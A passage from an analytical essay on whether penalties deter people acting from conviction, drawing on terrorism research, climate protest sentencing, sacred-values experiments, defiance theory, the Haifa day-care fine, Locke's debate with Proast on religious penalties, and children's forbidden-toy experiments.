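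Timing also makes the effect of a measure hard to judge. Governments tend to act when violence is at its worst, and it often declines from there anyway, which could have made Motorman look more effective than it was. A measure introduced while violence was still building up could look as if it had provoked attacks that were already coming. Researchers also can't tell from a count of attacks whether the IRA moved its efforts elsewhere, unless they look there too.

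A measure can deter some people even if attacks rise. If it deters 30 people who would have carried out attacks but provokes 40 others into carrying them out, an observer would see only ten more attackers. LaFree and colleagues accept that measures against terrorism might both increase and decrease later violence. Their study is therefore much better evidence about whether these measures reduced violence overall than about whether committed republicans feared them.

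Again, the motive was assumed. Someone who plants a bomb for the IRA probably believes in its cause, but he may also want revenge or the respect of his friends. LaFree's *In the shadow of 9/11* (2022) cites research in which many terrorists saw themselves as altruists making sacrifices for a noble cause, so the assumption is plausible for many of them. But it doesn't distinguish the most committed members from the doubtful ones, who are presumably easier to deter.

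### When the cost falls on someone else

No court can punish a suicide bomber after a successful attack, so he can respond only to threats against something he cares about besides his own life, such as his family's home. Efraim Benmelech, Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor tested whether bombers respond to such threats in *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (2015). Using records from the second Palestinian uprising, which began in 2000, they examined how the number of suicide attacks on Israeli targets varied with the Israeli army's house demolitions across places and over time.

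Suicide attacks fell immediately and significantly after the army's punitive demolitions, which targeted the homes of suicide attackers and others involved in terrorism. Attacks rose after precautionary demolitions, which the army carried out because of a house's location and not because of anything its owner had done.

Stigler's point about convicting the innocent may explain part of this difference. If the army destroys a house only when someone from the family has carried out an attack, a potential bomber can protect his family by not attacking. If the army may destroy the house anyway, he protects them less by holding back. That explains why precautionary demolitions wouldn't deter attacks, but not why attacks rose. The rise suggests that the demolitions also gave some people a new reason to attack.

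Incapacitation is less of a problem here than in Northern Ireland, because demolishing a dead man's house doesn't incapacitate anyone. It is still a problem where the army had also arrested the owner of the house. Displacement is still possible, since a man who decides against a suicide attack may attack with a rifle instead.

This study is better evidence about people who are ready to die than the hijacking study is about people with political convictions, because a suicide attack is fairly good proof that the attacker was ready to die. But it doesn't show why anyone decided not to attack. Some men may have given up the plan because they thought of their mothers' homes, or their mothers may have found out and stopped them. In the second case, the threat would have influenced the family, who wanted to keep the house and may never have shared the man's views about the attack.

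LaFree describes work by Laura Dugan and Erica Chenoweth on the same conflict that reached a different conclusion. They studied Israeli responses to Palestinian terrorism from 1987 to 2004 and found no evidence that repressive responses deterred it, while conciliatory ones tended to precede a fall in terrorism. The two results may be compatible, because Dugan and Chenoweth looked at repressive actions as a broad class. If some kinds reduce attacks while others increase them, the average could easily show no deterrence.

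Whatever their effect on attacks, punitive demolitions make people homeless for something that a relative did. A fall in attacks wouldn't answer that objection.

### Long sentences for climate protesters

English courts have sent some climate protesters to prison for years. In March 2025 the Court of Appeal ruled on a group of these sentences in *R v Hallam*. Roger Hallam, a founder of Extinction Rebellion, had been sentenced to five years for conspiring to disrupt traffic on the M25 motorway around London, and the court reduced this to four. The judges accepted that a conscientious motive can lessen an offender's blame, but not that it rules out a long sentence or one meant to deter others.

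The court faced the conflict Sverdlik found in Bentham between threatening a heavier penalty because the motive is strong and giving a lighter sentence because the motive is good. Its ruling settles how English judges should weigh the two. It allows them to aim at deterrence when sentencing, but it isn't evidence that their sentences deter.

Some older evidence suggests that environmental activists respond to legal penalties. Carson (2010), in *The Criminal Conduct of Radical Environmental and Animal Rights Groups*, concluded that members of such groups consider the morality of an act but also respond when legislation increases the penalties for it. She found no such effect for her other indicator of harsher consequences, which was based on the response to high-profile attacks. If she is right, the same person can act from moral conviction and still respond to penalties, as the protester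 with rent to pay seems to do.

It is less clear that her conclusion applies to people who sit in a road in daylight. People who burn down a building or release animals from a laboratory usually try not to get caught, so they can respond to a new law by being more careful as well as by stopping. People who sit in the road have already accepted arrest, but they may not be willing to accept the sentence too. New legislation can also give the police more powers, in which case a fall in offences might be partly due to incapacitation.

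Counting blockades before and after the long sentences would have the same problem. Suppose 200 people each take part in five blockades a year, for a total of 1,000 appearances. If the courts imprison 20 of them for a year, appearances fall to 900 even if nobody is afraid. If appearances fall to 600, fear of prison could explain the further drop of 300, but the group may also have run out of money, won a concession from the government, or moved on to marches that carry no risk of prison. And if the 20 prisoners were the organisers, many of the protesters who stayed away might still be willing to block a road but have nobody to tell them where to meet.

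To find out, a researcher would have to ask protesters before sentencing how strongly they believed in the blockades, and then see who stopped. If long sentences drive away mainly the half-convinced, there will be fewer blockades, but the remaining protesters will be the hardest to deter. A second increase of the same size would then probably achieve less than the first.

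## When does a penalty strengthen attachment to the act?

Some people who act from conviction may welcome the penalty. In *Of Crimes and Punishments*, a founding work of deterrence theory, Cesare Beccaria argued that the law should never use painful punishments against fanaticism, because fanaticism grows out of pride and "glories in persecution". He recommended infamy (public disgrace) and ridicule instead, which are harder for a fanatic to take pride in than physical pain.

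His point fits into Becker's model with one extra term. As before, let *b* be what the act is worth to the agent, *p* her chance of punishment and *f* the cost of the punishment to her. Let *g* be whatever she gains from the punishment, such as honour among her friends or publicity for her cause. When the court punishes her she loses *f* but gains *g*, so the threat deters her only if

*p*(*f* − *g*) > *b*.

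Suppose a blockade is worth €300 to the climate protester and her chance of punishment is 0.6. If nobody notices her punishment, *g* is zero and any fine above €500 deters her. If the honour is worth €200 to her whatever the size of the fine, the fine has to exceed €700 to deter her.

Raising the penalty deters her less when *g* grows with *f*. A newspaper is more likely to print her photograph if the court jails her than if it fines her €50, and her friends may admire her more for going to jail. Suppose each euro of penalty brings her *k* euros' worth of honour, so that *g* = *kf*. The condition becomes *p*(1 − *k*)*f* > *b*, and *f* has to exceed *b*/(*p*(1 − *k*)).

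| Honour per €1 of penalty (*k*) | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| €0 | €500 |
| €0.50 | €1,000 |
| €0.80 | €2,500 |
| €0.90 | €5,000 |
| €1 or more | No penalty is enough |

If *k* is above 1, a heavier penalty makes the blockade more attractive. With a *k* of 1.2, a €500 fine raises the total value of the blockade to €360, and a €2,000 fine raises it to €540. More certain punishment also makes the blockade more attractive. If her chance of the €2,000 fine goes up from 0.6 to 0.9, the total rises to €660.

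Honour needn't grow steadily with the penalty. A €600 fine that no newspaper mentions has an expected cost of €360, so she stays at home. Suppose the court replaces the fine with a month in prison. She would pay €2,000 to avoid prison, but the sentence also puts her on a front page, which is worth €1,800 to her. The expected cost of this heavier penalty is only €120, so she goes to the blockade.

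In all these cases *b* stays at €300. The protester cares no more about blocking roads than before, and she might lose interest in going to prison if newspapers stopped covering it. An increase in blockades after harsher sentences therefore wouldn't prove that the sentences had strengthened anyone's convictions.

Beccaria wanted to reduce *g* by ending the public's admiration for such offenders, but he gave no evidence that disgrace would do this. He recognised that the law can disgrace people only for what the public already thinks shameful. A protester whom half the country admires is therefore a poor target. He also thought that a state can't disgrace many people at once, because "the infamy of many resolves itself into the infamy of none". That would be a problem in Berlin, with its thousands of Letzte Generation proceedings. But perhaps honour also weakens when many people share it.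 The two-hundredth protester to go to prison may get much less press coverage than the first.

### Offers and threats against sacred values

In Becker's model, the state has about the same effect on the protester whether it fines her €500 for blocking the road or pays her €500 to stay at home. If both are certain, either one makes staying at home €500 better by comparison. Research on sacred values suggests that the model is wrong about the payment, at least for some people, but there is much less evidence about the fine.

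Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, put hypothetical peace deals to 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students living in the West Bank and Gaza. Everyone in the experiments opposed the compromise their deal required. The researchers called participants moral absolutists if they ruled out the compromise however much it would benefit their people. Moral absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about 80% of the refugees.

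Each participant responded to one of three randomly assigned versions of a deal. In one of the student experiments, the basic version created two states but required Palestinians to give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem. The second version added a payment from Israel of $1,000 a year to each Palestinian family for ten years. In the third, Israel paid nothing but formally gave up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank.

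The money made the moral absolutists angrier and increased their support for violent opposition to the deal. It had the opposite effect on students who opposed the compromise but didn't treat the issue as sacred, as an economist would expect, and the settlers showed the same split. The symbolic concession roughly halved the odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger and disgust, although it did not seem to make people more confident that the deal would work.

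None of these deals involved a threat, so Ginges and colleagues tested only benefits. They nonetheless concluded that attempts to settle such disputes by "increasing the costs or benefits" of different actions can backfire. Threats might work differently, because someone who takes money to give up Jerusalem has sold it, whereas someone who gives it up under threat can tell himself and his neighbours that he had no choice. A protester makes the same distinction if he would refuse any sum to stay at home but stays there to avoid prison.

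Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) tested a threat of sanctions in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran’s nuclear program*. They surveyed 1,418 Iranians online, 14% of whom held that Iran should not stop developing nuclear energy "no matter how great the benefits are". Participants were asked about a deal in which both Iran and Israel gave up their nuclear energy programmes. A second version added $40 billion for Iran, and a third added that the United Nations would impose more sanctions if Iran refused. Participants rated how much they would approve of the deal and predicted how angry it would make Iranians.

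Among people who held the sacred value, adding money or sanctions to the basic deal lowered approval and raised predicted anger. The researchers describe this as the first demonstration that material disincentives backfire as well as incentives. But they had found no significant difference between the money and the sanctions, so they combined the two groups and compared them with the basic deal. Fewer than 200 people across all three versions held the sacred value, or about 60 per version. With groups that small, a real difference between the money and the sanctions could easily go undetected, and the combined result could be due more to the money.

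The fall in approval is also weak evidence statistically. It passes the usual 5% threshold on the researchers' one-sided test (*p* = 0.041) but wouldn't on a two-sided one. The result for anger is stronger (*p* = 0.013), although it concerns how angry participants thought *other people* would be. Oddly, $40 billion made no detectable difference to the participants who had no sacred value at stake. Perhaps they thought the deal so unrealistic that its terms hardly mattered.

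In a second experiment, with 579 Iranians, Dehghani and colleagues asked about nuclear weapons instead of energy and found no backfire. They suggest that energy matters more to Iranians as a question of sovereignty and religion. However, only 75 people in this experiment treated nuclear weapons as a sacred value, and the difference between the two experiments was not statistically significant, so it is too early to conclude that threats backfire for energy but not for weapons.

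People's answers about a hypothetical deal are weak evidence of what they would do. Scott Atran, who worked on both studies, is careful to write of "stated willingness to use violence" in a summary for the Library of Social Science (2018). Dehghani and colleagues do cite behaviour: Iran enriched more uranium as the sanctions tightened. But other countries imposed the sanctions because of the enrichment, so the two would have risen together even if the sanctions had no effect on Iran.

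Anger at a penalty doesn't rule out deterrence. A new prison term for blocking roads may make a protester furious and still keep them at home. To find out whether the threat backfires, researchers would have to give people who hold a sacred value a real choice with a real penalty, and count how many go ahead with the act.

### Unfair punishment and defiance

Criminologists have studied people after real punishments, and they find that some offend less afterwards, some offend more and some carry on as before. The criminologist Lawrence Sherman (1993), in *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance*, proposed a theory of which people do which. He used "defiance" for an increase in offending that comes from a proud, shameless reaction to a punishment. It requires four things:

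1. The offender thinks the punishment unfair.
2. He has weak ties to society.
3. He feels that the punishment brands him as a bad person, and doesn't merely condemn what he did.
4. He refuses to acknowledge the shame it causes him.

Under this theory, an unfair punishment can still deter. The table gives the theory's predictions for people who think their punishment is unfair, as set out in *Defiance Theory and Life Course Explanations of Persistent Offending* (Bouffard and Piquero, 2010).

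| | Accepts the shame | Denies the shame |
|---|---|---|
| Strong ties to society | Deterrence | No effect |
| Weak ties to society | No effect, or possibly deterrence | Defiance |

Sherman developed the idea partly to explain why arrests for domestic violence have mixed results. In his model, according to a summary by Prison Fellowship International, offenders with strong social bonds react well to arrest and those with weak bonds react badly. A man with a job and neighbours whose opinion he values has something to lose from a second arrest.

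For years nobody tested the whole theory. Bouffard and Piquero made one of the first attempts, using records and interviews for 212 men born in Philadelphia in 1945 who had at least one police contact. They counted a second official contact as continued offending, and they describe the results as promising support for the theory.

The study's measures were rough. It counted a man as denying shame if he said that he had not feared anything after his first encounter with the police, such as his family's or employer's reaction. But a man could say this because he was defiant or because his family didn't mind. All 212 men had met the police, so the study compares reactions to a sanction and can't show what the men would have done without one. Those who felt badly treated may have got into more trouble anyway.

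John Braithwaite (2018), whose work Sherman had drawn on, is much more pessimistic about deterrence. He argues that defiance usually outweighs it, although he allows that a punishment which fails to deter one offender may slightly help to deter others.

It is unclear what the theory predicts for the climate protester. Suppose she thinks her sentence unfair and feels that the court has branded her a criminal. If she has a job, children and a large circle of friends, the theory implies that the punishment will either deter her or have no effect, depending on whether she accepts the shame. But her closest ties may be to other activists, and she may feel little connection to the society in whose name she was sentenced. In that case she could become defiant, except that Sherman's defiant offender feels shame and denies it, and a protester who is sure that she did right may not feel any.

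The theory also makes Beccaria's advice look risky, because infamy is designed to brand the offender, and branding is one of Sherman's conditions for defiance. Ridicule may take the glory out of punishment, as Beccaria says, but it might also drive a person with few other ties further into the movement. Which effect is larger presumably depends on whose opinion she cares about.

Sometimes a law gives people a reason to break it. Bouffard and Piquero note that in Paternoster and Simpson's study of corporate crime, people who thought a law unfair saw the chance to challenge it as a benefit of the offence. That benefit increases *b* in the formula, whether or not anyone is caught. Such a motive might have contributed to the backlash that LaFree and colleagues found after internment in Northern Ireland, but counting attacks can't distinguish it from revenge or easier recruiting.

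### A fine that parents treated as a price

One of the best-known cases of a penalty backfiring involved late pickups from day care, which nobody thought were good. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay with the children when parents came after the four o'clock closing time. For four weeks the researchers only counted late pickups. At the start of the fifth week, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for parents who came ten or more minutes late. The centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, and the researchers kept counting for four more weeks.

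The table shows the average number of late pickups per centre per week, worked out from the figures for the individual centres.

| | Before (weeks 1–4) | With the fine (weeks 5–16) | After (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine, though not at once, and stayed high after the fine was removed. The six centres together had averaged 48 late pickups a week before the fine. They had 39 in the first week of the fine, then 68, 85 and 103 in the next three.

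Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations, and their data can't rule out either. The first is that the fine gave parents information. Their contract didn't mention a penalty for lateness, so they may have worried that a centre would eventually expel a child. They learned from the fine that the worst they faced was 10 shekels. Suppose a mother had thought that another late pickup carried a 5% chance of losing a place worth 2,000 shekels to her. Her expected penalty was then 100 shekels, and the announcement of the fine cut it to 10. On this account the parents responded to penalties just as Becker assumed, and the fine backfired because it was smaller than the penalty they had imagined. The slow rise in lateness fits this well, since parents would have come a little later each week and found that nothing else happened.

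The second explanation is that the fine replaces guilt. A parent who came late had been taking advantage of a kind teacher, but once there was a fine he was buying extra child care. Suppose that being late is worth 15 shekels to a father but that he would pay 25 to avoid the guilt, so he comes on time. If a fine of 10 shekels replaces the guilt, he starts coming late. The guilt doesn't come back when the centre drops the fine ("Once a commodity, always a commodity", as Gneezy and Rustichini put it), so he can then come late without paying or feeling guilty.

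They accept that, on either account, a large enough fine would have worked. For the father, it would have had to exceed 15 shekels.

Neither account implies that the parents came to like lateness more. The guilt explanation could still apply to some protesters. A half-convinced protester may feel bad about the nurse stuck in the traffic jam, and a fixed fine might let the protester feel that she has paid for the trouble. A fully convinced protester who already thinks the jam is justified has less guilt for the fine to remove.

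In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), Gneezy and Rustichini repeated their experiment in ten centres over 18 weeks, this time recording each family separately. They report that lateness rose again under a 10-shekel fine and rose further once the fine ended, which makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke. The increase was greatest among the families that had been late most often before the fine.

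Fines for late pickup do not always increase lateness. In survey experiments that described a day-care fine to people online, respondents' answers implied that lateness would fall with the fine and return to its old level without it. Answers about an imagined fine are weak evidence of how people respond to a real one, but a real fine has also reduced lateness. The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents at its 32 municipal leisure centres in January 2013. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) found that late pickups fell by 40%, from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013.

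The town had consulted parents before introducing the fine, and had justified it by the trouble lateness caused the staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. The consultation and the appeal to the staff's interests may have preserved parents' guilt, and the possibility of exclusion meant that parents couldn't treat the fine as the worst that could happen. Because Asnières introduced all these measures together and had no centres without fines for comparison, we can't tell which measures mattered or how much lateness would have fallen anyway.

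### Resentment of control

The Haifa parents may have lost a reason to come on time because the fine put a price on lateness. People may also become less willing to do something simply because the state makes them do it, which economists call control aversion. It can be measured by how much a person's agreement to do something drops when a voluntary recommendation becomes an enforced rule.

Schmelz and Bowles (2026) report in *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design* on an April 2022 survey of a representative sample of 3,306 Germans about five lifestyle changes that would reduce carbon emissions. One was keeping the living room no warmer than 21°C. 63% agreed with following this limit when the government strongly recommended it but left it voluntary, compared with 25% when the government enforced it. The share who did not agree at all rose from 11% to 43%.

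Enforcement also lowered average agreement with each of the other climate measures, such as giving up short flights, but by less. Schmelz and Bowles also asked most of the sample about five Covid measures, including vaccination and masks. The average loss of agreement was 52% greater for the climate measures than for the Covid measures. The best predictor of the loss was the feeling that an enforced rule "restricts my freedom".

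People who described themselves as more altruistic were keener on the voluntary measures and also more averse to control. This makes sense if enforcement weakens a person's own wish to help, since only people who have that wish can lose it. A penalty may therefore most weaken the motives of the people who were most likely to help without one.

Among people who were convinced that masks and travel limits worked, however, agreement was higher when the state enforced them. For most of the climate measures too, people who believed a measure was effective were less control-averse, though this wasn't true for room temperature or eating less meat. Schmelz and Bowles warn that the belief may not be the cause, since a keen driver who hates the idea of a car ban may find it comfortable to believe that such bans don't work.

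The survey measured attitudes, not compliance. The researchers deliberately asked people whether they agreed with taking the action themselves. They point out that many people who disagree with a rule would obey it because the consequences of disobeying are too severe. A man who resents the temperature limit may still turn down his heating. In the formula, enforcing the rule adds an expected penalty and removes some of people's own willingness, so they obey less than before only if the loss of willingness is larger than the added penalty. The survey gives a good idea of the loss of willingness but does not measure how strongly the penalty deters people.

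For the same reason, Schmelz and Bowles don't think governments should abandon mandates. They give the example of a temporary ban on petrol and diesel cars in city centres. The ban makes some people less enthusiastic about electric cars as a way of helping the climate, but it also makes conventional cars less useful. If enough people switch, chargers become common and electric cars become cheaper, so others switch without being forced to and the government can lift the ban. If the ban reduces enthusiasm too much, however, drivers go back to conventional cars as soon as it ends. Schmelz and Bowles modelled this rather than observing it, and the outcome depends on how much enthusiasm is lost and whether it returns.

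## Can a penalty change what the agent believes to be good?

A man can turn down his heating to obey a rule he resents without changing his opinion of it. Sometimes the authorities want to change the opinion as well. For much of the seventeenth century, English courts could fine people who stayed away from their parish church, and many of these people believed that God wanted them to worship elsewhere. The fines could make people attend, but some defenders of religious penalties thought that a penalty could also help bring people to the true religion, which required them to believe in it.

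### Locke and Proast on religious penalties

John Locke, in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), argued that governments should not try to change people's religious beliefs through penalties, for three reasons. Neither God nor the people have given rulers authority over anyone's soul. Rulers have only force, and force can't produce belief. Even if force could produce belief, few souls would benefit, because rulers disagree about religion and at most one of their religions is true.

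The claim about belief rests on Locke's view that only "light and evidence" can change an opinion. If a magistrate threatens to confiscate a Baptist's house, the threat gives the Baptist no evidence about whether priests should baptise infants. He may go to the parish church to keep the house, but in Locke's view worship without belief won't save him, and it adds hypocrisy to his sins. Locke still accepts deterrence in general, and says in the same letter that fear of punishment should restrain people who would violate others' lives, liberty or property. For that purpose, the state needs to change only their conduct.

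The Oxford clergyman Jonas Proast, in *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider'd and Answer'd* (1690), agreed that force cannot convince anyone, but he thought most people had never properly examined their religion. In his account, they take it up because of their education, their admiration for somebody, or some worldly advantage, and then grow fond of it because it is theirs. When they want to show that they have reasons, they study only their own side of the controversy and become more confident. This is an early description of motivated reasoning, in which people argue towards a conclusion they are already inclined to reach.

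Proast argued that gentle persuasion fails with people who refuse to listen to it. He proposed penalising them until they asked themselves whether their religion was worth the trouble. They would then listen to the other side and be convinced by its arguments, so force would help only "indirectly and at a distance".

Proast thought the penalties had to be moderate, because confiscation, torture and execution usually have the opposite effect. The victims conclude that a religion which uses such methods isn't worth examining, and onlookers may suspect that people who endure so much must have good reasons. He declined to say how large a moderate penalty should be. His test was whether it would ordinarily get people of common discretion, who are not "desperately perverse and obstinate", to weigh the matter carefully. This gives a legislator little help, because it defines the right penalty as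 one that works. The test also excludes the people who are hardest to influence, and Proast left those he thought incurable to God.

In his reply, *A Second Letter Concerning Toleration* (1690), Locke granted that force can do some good indirectly, but he denied that this justifies it. Running a man through with a sword has been known to save his life by opening a hidden abscess, but that does not make it acceptable surgery. Proast had to show that penalties were likely to do more good than harm, and Locke thought they were likely to do more harm than good.

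One problem is that the law punishes the wrong people. It penalises everyone outside the national church, including those who have already considered the arguments and found them weak. Locke compares this to punishing everyone who stammers in order to stop people swearing. But nobody checks whether those who do attend have ever thought about their religion. Locke says some of them took the sacrament only to keep a job or get a licence to sell ale.

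Under Proast's method, the penalties also continue until the dissenter agrees, because the magistrate cannot tell whether someone who remains unconvinced has considered the arguments. In practice, this punishes dissenters for disagreeing, even those who have done so after considering the arguments.

Thinking harder does not guarantee that people reach the truth, either. Locke tells of two learned brothers named Reynolds, a Protestant and a Catholic, who argued on paper until each converted the other. Whichever religion was true, one brother left it after examining the question carefully. Locke adds that people who have done nothing wrong will resent even a light penalty, and that this resentment will turn them against the religion of those who punish them.

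His most general objection is that penalties can also lead people into error. If fines make English dissenters listen to Anglican ministers, they will also make French Protestants listen to Catholic priests. Suppose ten countries each penalise 1,000 dissenters, 100 in each country adopt the ruler's religion as a result, and only one ruler has the true religion. The penalties then bring 100 people to the truth and 900 to false religions, although some of the 900 were already mistaken.

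### Which of Locke's premises survive

Waldron (1988), in *Locke, Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution*, asked whether Locke's case could dissuade a persecutor today, and called it "inadequate and unconvincing". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Political Philosophy*, Waldron takes Locke's main argument to be that persecution is irrational because force acts on the will, and nobody can change a belief at will. He agrees with Proast that force can change beliefs indirectly. He adds that the argument does not apply to rulers who persecute for reasons other than changing beliefs, such as keeping the peace.

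Pascal had already suggested that people who can't simply decide to believe in God may come to believe indirectly, by choosing to go to Mass and mix with believers. A page on Oxford University Press's blog connects this to Proast, since a penalty for staying away from church would make people take this route.

A threat alone can't make anyone believe something, and Proast never said it could. This doesn't show that threats are useless for changing beliefs. In his second letter, Locke gave up the claim that they are useless and said he had never held it. He needs other premises to get from the limits of force to toleration, and those have stood up better to criticism.

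Some scholars think Waldron criticised a minor part of Locke's theory. *Locke and the politics and theology of toleration* holds that the ineffectiveness of persecution is only a supporting argument. According to *Lockean toleration and the victim's perspective* (2015), Locke argues that persecution makes its victims distrustful and hostile, and so less likely to convert. Read this way, the argument depends on psychology, and it might hold for some penalties and people but not others. In the German survey, for example, reactions to enforcement varied with whether people thought a measure worked.

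Other replies to Waldron set a higher standard for changing someone's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Susan Mendus's argument that a brainwashed person may sincerely state a belief that still isn't genuinely hers. Paul Bou-Habib reads Locke as requiring sincere inquiry, and inquiry under duress can't be sincere. This seems too strong. A student who reads a book only because there is an exam may still come to believe its conclusion because the argument convinces her.

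Locke's objection that rulers can be wrong about which religion is true has held up best. Proast thought it irrelevant, because a duty to promote the true religion is different from a duty to promote whatever religion a ruler thinks true. Alex Tuckness replies on Locke's behalf that we must judge a rule by what happens when fallible people follow it. Rulers told to promote the true religion by force will promote the one they believe in, and most will be wrong. The same objection applies to a government that wants to change minds about climate protest.

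Proast's mechanism could well work on a student who joined a blockade because her friends did. A €50 fine might make her ask for the first time whether blocking a road does any good, or what happens to an ambulance stuck in the queue. A court that fines everyone in the road will also fine the convinced protester, who may have thought about both questions for years. If so, she is like Locke's dissenter, who has already done the thinking that the penalty was supposed to prompt.

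### What punishment is supposed to do to her mind

Theories of punishment differ over whether the protester has to change her mind. On the ordinary deterrence theory she doesn't, because fear of the penalty is enough to deter her.

In *Taking Deterrence Seriously*, Lee (2017) argues that this theory is too shallow, because people also hold back from crimes out of self-respect or respect for others, even when they are sure nobody will catch them. Lee calls these internal sanctions and wants states to encourage them through moral education and rehabilitation, with the fear of punishment as a backup. These measures might well help with a thief who would be ashamed to steal if he thought about it. But the protester already has an internal sanction against staying at home, because she would lose self-respect if she let others sit in the road without her.

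*The Moral Education Theory of Punishment* (1984), by Jean Hampton, compares punishment to an electrified fence. A cow that touches the fence learns only to keep away from it, but a person can also ask why it is there. Hampton thought that punishment should help the offender see the moral reason for the barrier. In her theory, the state tries to teach the offender that the act was wrong, rather than condition her to avoid it, and must let her decide whether to accept the lesson.

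Hampton's theory is most plausible for someone who has never taken his victims seriously, such as a mugger who learns from losing his liberty what it is like to have someone override his wishes. The protester already knows that her blockade traps people in their cars, and she thinks protecting the climate justifies it. A prison term doesn't bear on whether she is right. It may show her how seriously other citizens take the disruption, which could give her some reason to reconsider if she respects their judgement, but she could learn that from a newspaper without being punished.

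Russ Shafer-Landau's *Can Punishment Morally Educate?* (1991) raises a similar objection, that punishment cannot educate people who are committed to their own values. An offender who already accepts that she did wrong doesn't need the lesson, and a committed one sees no reason in her suffering to accept it. A defender of Hampton could point to people in between, who half believe in what they did. This is a fair reply, but it means the education theory, much like Proast's argument, offers a method only for the undecided.

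The philosopher Antony Duff expects less of punishment. In *Punishment, Communication, and Community* (2001), he describes it as a kind of secular penance. The court tells the offender that she has wronged others, and the burden of the sentence is meant to keep her attention on that wrong, in the hope that she will repent and make amends. Because the court addresses her as someone who can reason, it must leave her free to reject its message. A penalty meant to deter fails if it doesn't deter, but Duff can defend a sentence that leaves the protester as convinced as she was before prison. He can say that the state still did what it owed to her and to the people she delayed, by taking the wrong seriously and telling her that she had done wrong.

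A judge could deliver the message without a prison sentence, but Duff answers that hardship helps an offender to attend to what she has done. His answer is close to Proast's case for moderate penalties and is open to some of Locke's objections. The protester may already have thought about what she did, and the state may be the one that is mistaken.

Kimberley Brownlee's *Conscience and Conviction* (2012) treats the protester as a speaker as well as a listener. Brownlee argues that civil disobedience has a better claim to be conscientious than quiet refusal does, because someone who breaks the law openly and tries to persuade others shows that she is willing to answer for her conviction, while a person who evades it privately risks little and explains himself to nobody. She also argues that the law should offer people who protest this way a defence. The Court of Appeal went only part of this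 way in *R v Hallam*, where it accepted that a conscientious motive can lessen blame.

If Brownlee is right, the protester began the conversation, and a judge who treats punishment as communication should be prepared to consider what the protester says, not merely wait for remorse. But sincerity doesn't make her right, since people could block a road just as openly, and with as much conviction, to stop a vaccination campaign.

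For retributivists, punishing the protester can be worthwhile even if she serves her sentence, still believes she was right, and goes straight back to the road. As Lee describes their view, punishment is good in itself because it gives offenders what they deserve, or because fairness requires it. On the fairness version, the protester has taken a freedom that other people gave up by accepting the law's limits, and punishment cancels her advantage.

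Retributivists still have to show that she deserves punishment. If she had a duty to block the road, it is hard to see why she deserves it. If she was wrong but sincere, many people would say she deserves less than someone who blocked the road for fun. The fairness version sounds odd for a woman who lost a day's pay and gained nothing for herself. A retributivist can answer that her advantage was the extra freedom, whatever she used it for.

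### Mild and severe threats against a favourite toy

Psychologists have tested whether a threat can change how much somebody likes a forbidden activity, starting with small children. *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior* (Aronson and Carlsmith, 1963) describes an experiment with 11 girls and 11 boys, all about four years old, at the Harvard Preschool. Each child ranked five toys by comparing them in pairs. The experimenter put the child's second favourite on a table, told the child not to play with it, and left the room for ten minutes.

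In the mild version, the experimenter said he would be annoyed if the child played with the forbidden toy. In the severe version, he said he would be very angry, would take all his toys home and never come back, and would think the child "just a baby". He then watched through a one-way mirror. No child played with the forbidden toy under either threat, although one or two touched it. Afterwards each child ranked the toys again. Every child went through both versions, on average 45 days apart, and half got the mild threat first.

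Several weeks later, the experimenter repeated the procedure with 11 of the children, but this time he made no threat and took the second-ranked toy away with him. The table shows how many children ranked the toy higher, the same or lower after the ten minutes.

| | Higher | Same | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild threat (22 children) | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Severe threat (22 children) | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| No threat, toy removed (11 children) | 7 | 4 | 0 |

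The difference between the effects of the two threats is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.003). The severe threat does not seem to have made the toy more attractive, since the toy rose in the rankings of 64% of the children after a severe threat and of 64% when nobody had threatened them (last row). The children may have grown tired of the other four toys, or thought that the experimenter considered this one special. The severe threat seems to have stopped them from playing with the toy without affecting how much they liked it. The mild threat also stopped them, but some of them came to like the toy less.

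Aronson and Carlsmith explained this with cognitive dissonance, the theory that people find it unpleasant to hold two conflicting thoughts and will change one of them to reduce the discomfort. A terrible threat gives a child an obvious reason to leave a good toy alone, but the chance that a man might be annoyed is a poor reason, so a child given only the milder threat decides that the toy wasn't much good. FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance* describes the same pattern with payments, where people who were paid a small amount changed their attitudes more than people who were paid a larger one.

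The evidence that the change lasted is much weaker. The children ranked the toys again at the start of their second session, about 45 days after the first threat. Of the 11 children who had received the mild threat first, 5 ranked the toy lower than before, compared with 2 of the 11 who had received the severe threat first. Aronson and Carlsmith report that this difference was not statistically significant.

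Jonathan Freedman (1965), in *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance*, measured what children did rather than how they ranked toys. He forbade schoolboys to play with a very desirable toy robot, under either a mild or a severe threat. Several weeks later, the boys who had resisted got a second chance to play with it, without any threat. Roughly 70% of the severely threatened boys played with the robot, compared with about 30% of the mildly threatened ones. In other groups, the experimenter had stayed in the room during the first session, so the boys could hardly give in, and the severity of the threat made little difference. Dissonance theory predicts this, since a boy who is being watched knows why he isn't playing.

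Freedman's result matters more than the rankings because it shows whether the act returns once the penalty is gone. After the severe threat, it mostly did. In *Dissonance, Self-Perception, and Honesty in Children* (1973), Mark Lepper found that the effect could extend to other temptations. Children who had resisted a toy under a mild threat cheated less in a later game than those who had resisted under a severe one.

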